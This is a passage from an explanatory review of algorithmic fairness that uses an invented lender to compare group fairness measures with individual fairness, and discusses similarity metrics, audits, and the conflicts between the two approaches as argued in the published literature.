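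E(U | G = A, J = j) = E(U | G = B, J = j) for every value j,

where E is the average. The assessor settles who is affected and which groups to compare, what benefit is at stake, and what, if anything, justifies a difference. The measure follows from the answers:

| Benefit | What justifies a difference | Measure | The lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| The loan | Nothing | Demographic parity | Fails, 50% and 20% |
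| The loan | Repayment | Equalised odds | Fails, because of the bad risks |
| The loan | Repayment, and only good risks have a claim | Equal opportunity | Passes, 80% and 80% |
| Being someone who repays | The decision | Full sufficiency | Fails, because of the refused applicants |
| Being someone who repays | The decision, and only approved applicants count | Predictive parity | Passes, 80% and 80% |

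One assessor might reason as follows. The people affected are the 2,000 applicants in groups A and B, and the benefit is a loan. Only applicants who would repay have a claim to one, so repayment is the justifier. It therefore does not matter that applicants who would default get more loans in group A than in group B. The right measure is equal opportunity, which the lender satisfies.

A different assessor agrees about the people and the benefit but thinks that past exclusion explains why fewer people in group B would repay. On this view, nobody in group A has earned a better chance of a loan, so nothing justifies a difference in approval rates. This assessor therefore uses demographic parity as the measure, and the lender fails it. To raise group B's approval rate to 50%, the lender would have to approve 300 more people. At most 40 of them would repay, so at least 260 would default, and the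 lender would lose at least $100,000.

Those defaults cast doubt on the assumption that a loan benefits everyone who gets it. Suppose a loan is worth +1 to an applicant who repays and −1 to one who defaults, and a refusal is worth 0. If nothing justifies a difference, the average benefit per applicant should be the same in both groups, but it is 0.30 in group A and 0.12 in group B. Even if the lender approved all 200 applicants in group B who would repay and nobody else in that group, the group's average would be only 0.20. The lender could therefore equalise the averages only by making group A worse off. So the second assessor has a good case that group B is owed something, but a weaker case that it is owed this loan.

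Repayment may also be the wrong justifier for someone who believes in desert. Suppose 300 of group B's 800 bad risks would default only because of a factory closure that did not affect group A. If they deserve loans as much as the 200 people in group B who would repay, 500 people in the group have a claim. The lender approved 160 of those who would repay and at most 40 of the unlucky ones, so it approved between 32% and 40% of those with a claim, compared with 80% in group A. The lender therefore satisfies equal opportunity on its records, but not if the unlucky defaulters also count as deserving. Its data would not show which defaulters were the unlucky ones.

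Baumann and Heitz apply the procedure to pretrial detention, using ProPublica's data and their own prediction model. They treat release as the benefit and argue that people who would not reoffend deserve it, which leads to equal false positive rates as the fairness criterion. With one cut-off for everyone, the model's decisions would detain 35% of Black defendants and 21% of white defendants who would not reoffend. Cut-offs of 0.51 for Black defendants and 0.44 for white defendants bring both rates to 30%, and overall accuracy falls only from 66.8% to 66.2%. However, much of this equality comes from detaining more white defendants who would not reoffend, since the white rate rises by nine points and the Black rate falls by five. Green notes that using different cut-offs by race would also be illegal in many American settings.

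The procedure is good at exposing disagreements, but it cannot settle them. Baumann and Heitz acknowledge this limit, noting that people in an open society may differ about the benefit and about what justifies inequality.

### Whether theories and measures really match

Hertweck and colleagues think that pairing each theory with a measure is too simple. One of them, Loi, also co-wrote the mapping by Heidari and colleagues. Most theories of justice concern how individuals fare, whereas group measures compare averages. Suppose a bank clerk grants loans by tossing a coin. Applicants who deserve a loan have the same 50% chance in every group, so comparing the groups shows no difference, but half of these applicants are refused. Conversely, a teacher might give every student in a small group a C when they all deserve a B. If the group is small enough, a measure taken over all students will show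 little inequality, and only a comparison between groups will reveal the bias.

They conclude that an assessor needs two tests. One measures how far individuals are from what they should get under the theory. The other checks whether these shortfalls fall more heavily on some groups. If good risks deserve loans under the theory, the lender passes the second test, but reporting only that result would leave out the 140 good risks the lender refused.

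The distinction matters most for theories other than strict equality. Suppose people need $100 a week to live on. In one group of 100 people, 95 have $101 and 5 have nothing, so the average is about $96. In another, 95 have $99 and 5 have $200, so the average is about $104. Replacing "individual" with "group" in the sufficiency theory would favour the second group because its average is above $100, even though 95% of its members do not have enough. Hertweck and colleagues instead compare the share of people in each group who are above the threshold.

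They raise a similar objection to Heidari and colleagues' proposal to maximise the average benefit of the worst-off group, because the worst-off individuals may belong to a group that is well off on average. They would instead look at the worst-off 5% of people and check whether some groups are overrepresented, or compare the worst-off 5% within each group.

This criticism affects how to interpret group measures more than which ones to use. Hertweck and colleagues accept that, under an egalitarian theory, checking whether groups benefit equally on average is a reasonable test for unfair shortfalls, and the standard measures work in much the same way. They also discuss a proposal by Brent Mittelstadt and colleagues to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates, which removes the incentive to level down. If every group needed a true positive rate of at least 75%, the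 lender would pass.

*Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* points out that comparisons between groups can miss another shortfall. Equal error rates across groups still allow errors to be more common for one outcome than another, yet there is no obvious reason why some individuals should deserve a higher chance of a prediction error than others. In group B, for example, the lender misjudges 20% of good risks but only 5% of bad ones.

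Group rates do not describe individuals' chances either. Sune Holm argued that certain measures of this kind apply the philosopher John Broome's principle of fairness. In *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, Castro and Loi reply that Broome's principle would here require equal chances for actual individuals. The lender approves 80% of good risks in each group, but this does not give each of them an 80% chance, because a fixed rule determines the outcome once an applicant's file is complete.

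Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, build a proof on this fact. They start from a definition like that of fair equality of chances, but count every trait other than the justifier as morally arbitrary. For the lender, let the justifier be repayment. Now divide the applicants into those whose files pass the cut-off and those whose files do not. Having a passing file is not the same as being a good risk, so by definition it is arbitrary. Among good risks,

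P(D = 1 | Y = 1, file passes) = 1 and P(D = 1 | Y = 1, file fails) = 0.

The 560 good risks in one group are certain to get a loan and the 140 in the other are certain not to, so the rule is unfair to the second group. Groups like these can be constructed for any deterministic rule that makes mistakes, unless it gives everyone the same decision. A lottery avoids this unfairness because nothing about an applicant determines the result in advance, but it also ignores who would repay.

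One could object that a passing file is not arbitrary, because it makes repayment more likely. Cangiotti and Loi answer that sex might also correlate with the right outcome, and most people would still think it unfair to decide by sex. That is true, but it suggests that deciding by sex is objectionable for some further reason, such as the role of sex in past discrimination. Nobody thinks of people whose files the lender rejects as a socially salient group. The principle that Loi and colleagues defend covers only socially salient traits, so the proof does not refute it.

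The proof does show that an assessor cannot work out which groups to compare from a theory of who deserves what. Cangiotti and Loi describe two ways to respond. An assessor could give up on fairness between groups and minimise the number of people who do not get what they deserve, or could look for a separate account of which groups matter. They prefer the second. Relational equality is one such account, in which the groups that matter are those that others have treated as inferior.

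### Reforming what surrounds the decision

Green uses relational equality to argue that the usual search for the right measure has the wrong starting point. He calls this approach "formal algorithmic fairness" because it examines a decision in isolation. Suppose the lender could predict repayment perfectly. It would approve 500 people in group A and 200 in group B, satisfying equalised odds, predictive parity and calibration, but the impact ratio would still be 0.40. If injustice caused group B's lower repayment rate, lending based on perfect predictions would perpetuate that injustice. *The Long Arc of Fairness* (Schwöbel and Remmers, 2022) makes a similar point about a bank that lends only to the wealthy. The bank's decisions may be highly accurate, yet people from poorer families never get the chance to borrow and invest.

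Green argues that the conflict between measures becomes troubling when an oppressed group both has the trait that counts against people more often and is subject to a decision that harms people who have it. Reformers can address either condition. His "relational response" reduces the disparity before the decision. If better wages or schooling raised group B's repayment rate to 50%, a lender with the same error rates in both groups could pass all five group measures. His "structural response" reduces the harm that follows an unfavorable prediction. For example, a town could offer grants for essential repairs so that people refused a loan would not have to go without heating.

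Green's main example is pretrial detention. He suggests reducing the gap in crime risk through education, welfare and affordable housing, and responding to high risk with support instead of jail. He cites several jurisdictions that stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Algorithms might help with such reforms, for instance by clearing old criminal records faster, but Green wants reformers to choose the goal before they consider an algorithm.

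Green argues persuasively about where the largest gains are likely to be, but his approach is less of an escape from the impossibility results than his paper's title suggests. The equations still hold as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. His reforms make the conflict smaller or less harmful, and some will take decades. He acknowledges that his approach provides no precise roadmap, that people will disagree about which inequalities are unjust, and that formal measures are appropriate when a decision neither reflects nor worsens a social hierarchy.

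For ordinary loans, equal opportunity has the best case of the five measures, because it protects good risks without encouraging defaults. An assessor who uses it should also report how many good risks were refused and the gap in selection rates, and explain why they treat repayment as the justifier. The lender can do something about the 140 good risks it turns away, but governments and other institutions have more power over why only 200 of group B's 1,000 applicants would repay.

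## Testing whether similar people are treated alike

The invented lender approves 80% of the good risks in each group, but an applicant cannot tell from that figure whether the lender treated her like other people with similar files. Group measures can even hide deliberate mistreatment. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes how a firm could satisfy demographic parity by choosing unqualified members of a minority, then use their poor results to justify discriminating later. The paper proposes individual fairness instead, which requires a rule to treat similar people similarly.

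### The condition and how to satisfy it

For every two people x and y, Dwork and colleagues require

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y).

M is the decision rule, which gives each person a probability of each outcome instead of a definite outcome. D is the distance between two people's probabilities. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, D can be the difference between their chances of approval. On the right, d(x, y) is how different the two people are for the task at hand. It runs from 0, for people who are alike in every way that matters, to 1, for people so different that the rule may treat them in opposite ways.

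Suppose two loan applicants are 0.02 apart and have scores of 0.49 and 0.51. A lender with a cut-off of 0.50 refuses the first and approves the second. Their chances of approval are 0 and 1, so their treatment differs by 1, fifty times what the condition allows. If the lender instead approves them with probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51, their treatment differs by 0.02 and the condition holds.

Many rules satisfy the condition, including approving everyone and giving everyone the same 30% chance of approval. Dwork and colleagues choose the one with the lowest expected loss for the decision maker. They show how to find it efficiently with linear programming, a standard method for optimising a quantity under constraints.

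For example, suppose one applicant has a 90% chance of repaying and another has a 76% chance. The lender gains $100 if a loan is repaid and loses $400 if it isn't, so it expects to make $50 by approving the first applicant and lose $20 by approving the second. Without the fairness condition, it would approve only the first. If the two applicants are 0.2 apart, the condition lets their approval probabilities differ by at most 0.2. The lender then does best by approving the first for certain and the second with probability 0.8, which earns it $34 on average, $16 less than without the condition.

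### Cut-offs and lotteries

Ben-David and colleagues point out that when people's details vary continuously, the only yes-or-no rules that satisfy the condition treat everyone the same. For example, a lender might approve an applicant earning $60,000 and refuse one earning $30,000. If possible applicants stood in a line between them, each earning a cent more than the last, refusal would have to change to approval somewhere, and the two neighbours at that point would get opposite decisions despite being almost identical. A lender that considers only its 2,000 real applicants could avoid this result, but only if every approved applicant were at the full distance of 1 from every refused one.

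A lender that wants to distinguish between applicants generally needs a lottery. How much profit it loses depends on the scale of the similarity measure. Suppose applicants' repayment probabilities are known and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a cut-off of 0.8 earns the lender an average of $10 per applicant. If the distance between two applicants is the difference in their probabilities, the most profitable rule that treats similar applicants similarly refuses everyone below 0.6 and approves the rest with a probability equal to their score minus 0.6. Even someone certain to repay then has only a 40% chance of a loan. The lender's profit falls to $2.67 per applicant, and the share of applicants who get loans from 20% to 8%.

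If a difference of 0.2 in repayment probability counts as the full distance of 1, the best rule is much closer to ordinary lending. The lender refuses everyone whose repayment probability is below 0.7, approves everyone above 0.9 and holds a lottery for those in between, with the chance of approval rising steadily from 0 to 1. The lender still approves 20% of applicants and earns $9.17 per applicant.

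This kind of lottery makes small mistakes less damaging. If a wrongly recorded late payment lowers someone's score from 0.81 to 0.79, they would be refused a loan under a cut-off of 0.8, while under the lottery their chance of getting one falls from 55% to 45%. But two people with identical files can get opposite answers, and the lender can give the unlucky one no reason except chance. Dwork and colleagues used the example of a website choosing which credit card to show each visitor, where luck can even out over many visits. Someone applying for a mortgage may get only one draw.

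Cut-offs are also predictable and easy to apply. Fleisher's *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* summarises Johnson and Jordan's objection that a strict rule of treating like cases alike would forbid a minimum driving age. Few people think it unfair that someone a day too young has to wait to drive.

### Where the similarity measure comes from

The definition does not specify who is similar to whom. Ben-David and colleagues say it "outsources" the problem of defining fair decisions to the task of finding the right measure of similarity. According to Benítez-Peña and colleagues, the difficulty of specifying this measure is a main reason individual fairness has been less common in practice than group fairness.

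Dwork and colleagues want the measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and expect that usually either a regulator would impose it or a civil rights organisation would propose it. They note that lenders already use something like it in credit scores. But if an assessor measured similarity by the lender's own score, the test could not reveal mistakes in that score. A bank that gave applicants named Jamila lower scores would pass, because those scores would make them count as different from everyone else.

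A separate source of judgment is therefore needed. *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness* (Ilvento, 2019) proposes asking a fair-minded expert, called an arbiter. People find it hard to give consistent numbers for how different two applicants are, but they can more easily say whether applicant A is more like B or C. The method picks a reference applicant, uses these comparisons to rank everyone else by distance from that person, and asks the arbiter for numbers at only a few points in the ranking. If one applicant is 0.3 from the reference and another is 0.5, the two must be at least 0.2 apart, so the method records 0.2 as the distance between them.

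The true distance could be as much as 0.8. An underestimate is safe in one respect, because it sets a stricter limit, and any rule that satisfies that limit also satisfies the true one. But if most estimates are near zero, the rule must treat almost everybody alike. Ilvento reduces this problem by repeating the exercise with several reference applicants and keeping the largest distance found for each pair.

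*Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations* (Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum, 2019) describes a method that uses human judgments of which pairs of people are equally deserving, instead of numerical distances. The method links those pairs and trains a model on a version of the data that places linked people close together. Only a sample of the training data needs such judgments. For groups that are hard to compare, people rank the members of each group separately, and the method links those at the same level. For instance, researchers in machine learning tend to have more citations than equally successful researchers in programming languages, so the method would link the top tenth of one field to the top tenth of the other. If the lender did this, it would treat the top tenth of group B as equal to the top tenth of group A. Like Roemer's proposal, this assumes that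 the difference between the groups is a matter of luck.

Recent work deals with incomplete and mistaken answers. *FairExpand* (2025) addresses cases where similarity is known for only some pairs. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (Olson, Deng and colleagues, 2026) also uses judgments of whether a person is more like B or C, but allows for experts' mistakes, especially on close calls. In its model, if the squared distances to B and C are 1 and 2, an expert wrongly picks C about 27% of the time. An algorithm then searches for the weights on income, debt and other facts that make the experts' answers most likely. Models that Olson and colleagues trained to be fair under the learned measure did almost as well under the true one. Because the researchers generated both the true measure and the answers, these tests could not show whether real experts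 share such a measure.

In *Elicited Adaptation* (Shah, 2026), ten annotators judged the similarity of defendants in 500 Black pairs and 500 white pairs from the COMPAS data, without seeing their race. Agreement was moderate, at 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect. Another 60 people then looked at defendants whom the resulting measure counted as similar and said whether the gap between their risk scores was acceptable. The gap that the typical respondent would accept half the time was 0.039 among Black respondents and 0.063 among white respondents, but the samples do not establish a real difference between the two panels.

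When people disagree about the standard, satisfying every side can require larger changes to scores than satisfying any one side. Suppose a lender gives four applicants scores of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. One panel thinks the first two scores should be within 1/6 of each other, and likewise the last two. Another panel thinks this only of the middle pair. Under Shah's analysis, the lender could satisfy either panel without moving any score by more than 1/12. To satisfy both, it would have to move some scores by 1/4, because the three limits of 1/6 add up and the first and last applicants could be no more than 1/2 apart.

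### Searching for pairs that break the condition

Once an auditor has a measure of the distance between two applicants, the basic test is to check whether the difference in their treatment exceeds that distance. A computer can do this for all 1,999,000 pairs among the lender's 2,000 applicants. But the file may not contain anyone close to a particular applicant, so finding no violations may only mean that nobody similar applied.

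Auditors can get around this by inventing applicants. Olson and colleagues start with each real person and search for an invented person who is similar, according to the similarity measure, but on whom the model does much worse. They then divide the model's error on the invented person by its error on the real one. If a model gives a score of 0.8 to a real person who repaid and 0.4 to a similar invented one, the errors are 0.2 and 0.6, and the ratio is 3. For a fair model, the average ratio should not be much above 1.

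A ratio near 1 can also mean that the search failed. In the main tests by Olson and colleagues, all ten average ratios were between 0.996 and 1.007, but five were below 1. A perfect search could never produce a ratio below 1, since it could always return the person it started from. The shortfalls are tiny, but they suggest that the search did not always find the worst case. An auditor can check a search by planting a known violation in a copy of the model and seeing whether the search finds it. When a search reports a bad pair, the auditor should check that the invented twin could exist, because an unrealistic one, such as an 18-year-old with a long credit history, is weak evidence of unfairness.

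Averages can also hide breaches. Lahoti and colleagues measure consistency as 1 minus the average difference in predictions between linked people. If a lender approved one person and refused the other in 50 of 10,000 linked pairs, its consistency would be 0.995, even though each of those 50 refusals went to someone as deserving as the person approved.

A model can score very well on consistency without being useful. On one set of artificial data, the method with the best consistency in Lahoti and colleagues' comparison accepted almost everyone. It scored about 0.55 for ranking good candidates above bad ones, where guessing scores 0.5, and the researchers dismissed the result.

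Shah found that a model could pass more subtly if every score's distance from 0.5 was cut to a tenth, so that 0.9 became 0.54 and 0.1 became 0.46. The share of similar pairs with an unacceptable score gap fell from 22% to zero. But decisions made at a cut-off of 0.5 did not change, so any similar people on opposite sides of it still got opposite answers. Accuracy stayed at 68%, but the scores became much worse estimates of probability. An auditor can catch this by comparing decisions as well as scores and by checking whether the scores still match actual outcomes. When Shah instead trained a model to keep the gaps within limits set by respondents, violations fell to 3% of similar pairs and accuracy fell by about one percentage point.

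### Never preferring the less qualified

Meritocratic fairness is an alternative criterion that doesn't require measuring distances between people. *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) traces it to 2016 work by Joseph and colleagues, who held that it is unjust to prefer a less qualified person to a better qualified one. If x is better qualified than y, x's chance of selection must be at least as high as y's.

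A cut-off applied to an accurate score satisfies this requirement. The applicant with a score of 0.51 gets the loan, the one with 0.49 does not, and nobody has lost out to someone less qualified. When a lender does break the rule, it is clear who has the complaint, which Dwork and colleagues' condition leaves open. (The formal statement by Ben-David and colleagues also forbids giving unequally qualified people the same chance. No yes-or-no rule could comply once three applicants had different levels of merit.)

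The requirement is harder to meet while a lender is still learning who is likely to repay. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* (2016) describes algorithms that never favour one person over another unless it is certain who is better. Suppose a lender estimates one applicant's chance of repaying at between 0.70 and 0.85 and another's at between 0.78 and 0.92. Because the ranges overlap, the lender must give both applicants the same chance of getting a loan until it has more data. This can protect applicants whom a lender might otherwise pass over because their credit files contain little information.

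Meritocratic fairness does not limit how much better the lender may treat someone only slightly better qualified. Some later work uses the term for a different rule. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) requires chances to be proportional to merit, so someone with twice the merit gets twice the chance. A cut-off that satisfies the original rule would usually violate this one.

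Fleisher's main criticism is that oppression affects who has the qualifications that count as merit, so a rule that rewards merit is likely to reproduce the effects of oppression. *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits* (2022) partly addresses this by selecting the candidate who ranks highest relative to his or her own group, but it relies on the same assumption as Roemer's proposal.

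### Fleisher's objections to individual fairness

Fleisher accepts that treating similar people very differently is evidence of unfairness, but denies that similar treatment defines fairness or that an assessor should rely on it alone. One reason is that a rule can treat similar people alike while treating everyone badly. For example, a college could reject every applicant, or a court could raise every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason.

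The best reply is that these are non-comparative wrongs, which some researchers do not count as unfairness. Another is that Dwork and colleagues choose the rule with the lowest loss among those that comply, so a college that wants students would not reject every applicant. Neither reply helps the rejected applicants much. The decision maker's loss need not include the harm to them, so an assessor still has to ask whether the decisions are accurate and justified.

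Fleisher also doubts that experts can supply an unbiased measure. Averaging many answers removes random mistakes but not a prejudice that the experts share. If arbiters typically place applicants from groups A and B 0.1 too far apart, averaging a thousand answers will leave the same error, and a lender could use it to justify a gap of ten percentage points in the applicants' chances. Ilvento had already suggested a check for bias, although Fleisher writes that researchers in this field had not explicitly considered implicit bias. In Ilvento's check, an arbiter first says whether a sensitive trait should affect a particular judgment. If not, other arbiters judge the same case with the trait removed or changed, and a different result indicates a problem. This should catch some bias, although names, schools and neighbourhoods may still reveal the trait. Fleisher recommends using group measures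 alongside individual ones, since group measures can reveal a pattern that no single comparison shows.

A deeper objection is that someone must decide what is fair before building the similarity measure. Fleisher compares two universities. One prefers white applicants because racism on campus makes it harder for Black students to succeed. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because of possible bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Each could construct a measure under which it treats similar people similarly. We need a moral judgment to say that only the second measure is acceptable, or even that it is better, and the condition does not provide one.

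So the condition does not define fairness, but it can still be useful. As Fleisher acknowledges, a similarity measure can combine many moral judgments, and people can then use the condition to find decisions that conflict with them. Choosing a group measure also requires a prior moral judgment. If the similarity measure is public, as Dwork and colleagues want, critics can at least see which judgments went into it and challenge them.

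Fleisher's last objection is that some values may not fit on a single scale. An admissions committee cannot choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. They have the same grades and test scores. Claire then retakes the test and gains 20 points, but the committee still cannot decide. Fleisher concludes that Bridget is at almost no distance from Claire either before or after the retake, say 0.01 each time. Yet the committee clearly prefers Claire with the extra points to Claire without them, so those two versions of her must be further apart, say 0.03. That is impossible for a true distance, because the direct route from one point to another cannot be longer than a detour through a third:

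0.03 > 0.01 + 0.01.

One option is to drop this property of distances. Dwork and colleagues note that their basic definition does not need it, although some of their proofs do. Fleisher replies that a single number for each pair of people would still misrepresent values that cannot be traded off against each other. Fleisher suggests exploring a partial ranking of who is more similar to whom, which would put weaker limits on how differently a rule could treat people.

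Another weakness in the argument is that the committee's indecision does not show that Bridget and Claire are similar. The committee may be undecided because they are very different, with strengths it cannot compare. If the distance between them is 0.3, the contradiction disappears. But the condition would then let the university give Claire a chance of admission 30 percentage points higher than Bridget's, even though it has no reason to prefer her. A lender concerned only with repayment can largely avoid this problem, because it can compare applicants on one scale. The problem returns if the lender also wants to consider need or past exclusion.

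## Checking whether individual and group fairness conflict

Suppose the invented lender raises group B's selection rate from 20% to match group A's 50% by lowering group B's cut-off until 300 more people pass. At most about 13% of these 300 would repay, compared with 20% of the people it still refuses in group A. If its scores are accurate, the lender must be approving some people in group B who score about 0.13 or less while refusing some in group A who score 0.20 or more. A refused applicant in group A could object that anyone in group B with the same score would get a loan.

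This is a complaint about individual fairness, which requires a rule to treat two people no more differently than they differ in ways that matter for the task. But if the lender keeps one cut-off, the 30-point gap between the groups remains. Whether individual and group fairness conflict depends on how the groups differ and on who counts as similar, although much of the technical literature concludes that they do.

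### When similar treatment produces equal rates

*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) describes six loan applicants, three from each of two groups. Two people in each group have the one attribute that matters for the loan. A lender that approves only those four treats similar applicants alike and gives both groups the same selection rate, two in three.

Dwork and colleagues proved a general result that explains why this works. If everyone in group A is paired with someone in group B and the rule is individually fair, the approval chances of the two people in each pair differ by no more than the distance between them. The groups' selection rates therefore differ by no more than the average distance across all the pairs. This holds for every pairing, so the tightest limit is the smallest average that any pairing gives, which is called the earthmover distance.

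For example, suppose applicants are either strong or weak, with 500 strong ones among the 1,000 in group A and 200 among the 1,000 in group B. The best pairing matches as many applicants as possible with others of the same strength, which leaves 300 strong applicants in group A paired with weak ones in group B. If the distance between a strong and a weak applicant is 0.2, the average distance across all pairs is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so no individually fair rule can produce a gap of more than 6 percentage points between the groups. If the distance is 1, the gap can reach 30 points.

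Dwork and colleagues see problems both with imposing equal rates on groups that differ a lot and with leaving the rates unequal. Their example concerns loan advertisements and can be illustrated with 1,000 people. A minority of 100 includes 90 people with low credit scores, and the other 900 people also include 90 with low scores. An advertiser wants to show better terms to people with high scores. To give the minority an equal chance of seeing those terms, it would have to treat most of the minority's low scorers like high scorers. Individual fairness would then require the same treatment for the other 90 low scorers, so nearly everyone would have the same chance, whatever their credit score.

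If equal rates are not required, a hostile advertiser could show low scorers a message that puts them off. This would drive away 90 of the 100 people in the minority but only 90 of the other 900. Individual fairness would not prevent this, because everyone with a low score would see the same message.

Dwork and colleagues suggest a compromise that keeps equal rates between groups and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes similar treatment across groups. It matches each person in one group with people in the other, keeping the distances as small as possible, and gives that person the average of their matches' chances. In the example of strong and weak applicants, suppose the lender approves only the strong ones in group A. All 200 strong applicants in group B then get loans. Each of the 800 weak ones gets a 37.5% chance, which brings group B's rate to 50%, while weak applicants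 in group A get no chance. If the weak applicants in group B resemble the people the invented lender refuses there, only about 15 of the 300 weak applicants approved in group B would repay.

### Adjusting scores to close the gap

*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) studies a lender or college that changes its scores as little as possible to give every group the same score distribution. Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in two groups, with scores spread evenly from 0.3 to 1 in group A and from 0 to 0.7 in group B. The smallest adjustment pairs applicants who have the same rank in their own groups and gives both the average of their two scores. Every score in group A falls by 0.15 and every score in group B rises by 0.15, so two applicants who both started at 0.5, one from each group, end up at 0.35 and 0.65.

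Xu and Strohmer prove that this kind of adjustment always violates the strict form of individual fairness, unless the groups' scores already had the same distribution or the groups had no scores in common. The two people who started at 0.5 were at distance zero, so any difference between their adjusted scores is a violation. Adjusting the scores only part of the way also violates the strict form.

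A looser condition leaves more room. It requires people whose scores start within ε of each other to end up within δ. The adjustment is sure to satisfy this if no score moves by more than

(δ − ε)/2,

since two people can start ε apart and then move in opposite directions. If "similar" means within 0.02, the second lender would need δ to be at least 0.32, which hardly counts as similar treatment. With a stricter δ of 0.12, each score could move by 0.05. That is a third of the full adjustment, and it would reduce the gap between the groups' average scores from 0.30 to 0.20.

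The theorem in this work covers only the adjustments that change scores least for a given reduction in the gap. Benítez-Peña and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they cite it as showing that, under common conditions, group and individual fairness are compatible only in trivial cases. Suppose savings differ between the groups but payment records do not. A lender that considered only payment records would approve both groups at the same rate and treat people with identical files identically. Its decisions would be less accurate, but not trivial.

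Their review sorts methods that pursue both kinds of fairness into nine mechanisms, which belong to three families:

| Family | Mechanisms |
|---|---|
| Change the data or how the model represents people | Editing records; giving some records more weight; grouping similar people in a new representation; adding invented counterparts from another group |
| Change the training objective | Penalising unfairness; penalising different predictions for similar people; training against a second model that tries to guess a person's group |
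| Change the results | Using a different cut-off for each group; revising uncertain decisions near the cut-off |

Penalties are the most common mechanism. In a typical version, the model minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × (gap between groups) + λ₂ × (unequal treatment of similar people).

Raising λ₁ gives more weight to closing the gap between groups, which often reduces consistency between individuals, and raising λ₂ does the reverse. Benítez-Peña and colleagues report that some settings improve both, but they found little guidance on how to choose the weights. Most tests used the same few data sets, including COMPAS, and only one study systematically compared fairness, accuracy and computing requirements. Better experiments could show the trade-offs each choice of weights involves, but how much inconsistency between two applicants is worth accepting for a smaller gap between groups is a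 moral question that experiments can't settle.

### Changing who counts as similar

Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that this trade-off is usually a sign that the decision maker has not settled which differences between people matter. Individual fairness rests on Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike, which can't be applied until someone settles that question. For example, a man and a woman count as similar only if we leave out their sex, and we need a reason to do so.

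Egalitarian theories give such reasons. Luck egalitarians, for example, would discount advantages that people did not choose. The same theories also support equal rates between groups, so individual and group measures can serve the same aim. A college comparing individual applicants could use their raw test scores, or it could count a student who took the exam in a second language as better qualified than a native speaker with the same score.

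In Binns's main example, a college concludes that adversity lowers the scores of applicants from one group by an average of 100 points on the SAT, an American admissions test. It therefore treats a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. Two applicants from different groups who both score 1500 are then not similar, so making different decisions about them need not violate individual fairness. Someone who objects to the different decisions has to dispute the claim about adversity.

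Binns pairs measures according to what the decision maker believes about the gap:

| Cause of the gap | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| People's own choices | Similarity on the recorded facts | Calibration within groups |
| Unjust conditions | Similarity after adjusting for those conditions | Demographic parity |

The familiar conflict is between demographic parity and treating people similarly when their recorded facts are similar. These criteria rest on different beliefs about what causes the differences between groups. Two group measures can conflict for the same reason. Binns interprets the COMPAS dispute this way, linking equal false positive rates to a belief in structural bias and calibration to a belief that the differences are benign.

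The measures in each row fit together less neatly than the table suggests. A lender that scored people only by their group could be calibrated while giving opposite answers to applicants with identical files. In the second row, the two measures agree only if unjust conditions explain the whole gap. Suppose the second lender uses a cut-off of 0.65 and adds points to every score in group B to allow for those conditions:

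| Points added in group B | Effective cut-off in group B | Approved in group A | Approved in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | 50% | 7% |
| 0.10 | 0.55 | 50% | 21% |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 50% | 50% |

If the evidence supports an adjustment of 0.10, the adjusted similarity measure still conflicts with demographic parity. Binns acknowledges that equal rates may be the simplest workable assumption when nobody can measure the effect of injustice precisely. This supports using demographic parity as an approximation, but an applicant in group A could reasonably ask how accurate it is.

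### Whether the records reflect the world

The two beliefs in the table are close to two assumptions that *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) had already identified. The paper distinguishes what a decision maker wants to know from what it can observe. For example, a college may care about an applicant's grit but have only their survey answers. Under the assumption "what you see is what you get", the observations reflect the real differences between people, apart from small errors. Under "we're all equal", the groups are essentially the same in the qualities that matter, so any large difference between them in the observations comes from how society or the data collection treats them.

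If the observations are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar records alike also treats people who are really similar alike. If the groups are really equal, a rule that gives them equal results does not discriminate between them. A decision maker who picks the wrong assumption can do harm. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) points out that if the police are much more likely to arrest one of two groups that reoffend equally often, a model that treated arrest records as accurate would probably lead to longer sentences for that group. Friedler and colleagues show that if two groups really differ, forcing equal results can leave members of the better-performing group worse off than less skilled members of the other.

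A lender cannot tell from its records alone which assumption is true, because the accuracy of the records is in doubt. Both assumptions could also be wrong, since Group B might really repay less often while biased record-keeping exaggerates the difference.

"We're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ now, but only because of circumstances beyond people's control, and that the decision maker should treat them as equal anyway. Friedler and colleagues treat the two readings as mathematically the same, but they have very different consequences for a lender, as another example from Binns shows. A bank's records show women repaying less often than men. One possible cause is that clerks gave men more time before marking a payment late. Another is that women are more often single parents, with unpredictable expenses.

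If the clerks caused the gap, the records understate how reliable the women are. Correcting the scores makes them more accurate, and the bank gains good customers. If unpredictable expenses caused the gap, the scores may be accurate, and raising them means lending to women who are more likely to default. Lower payments or more flexible due dates might then help more than a different cut-off. The assessor therefore needs to know how a gap arose as well as whether it is unjust. The assessor can often investigate the cause directly, for example by checking how many days clerks waited before recording late payments by men and by women.

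### Being judged as an individual

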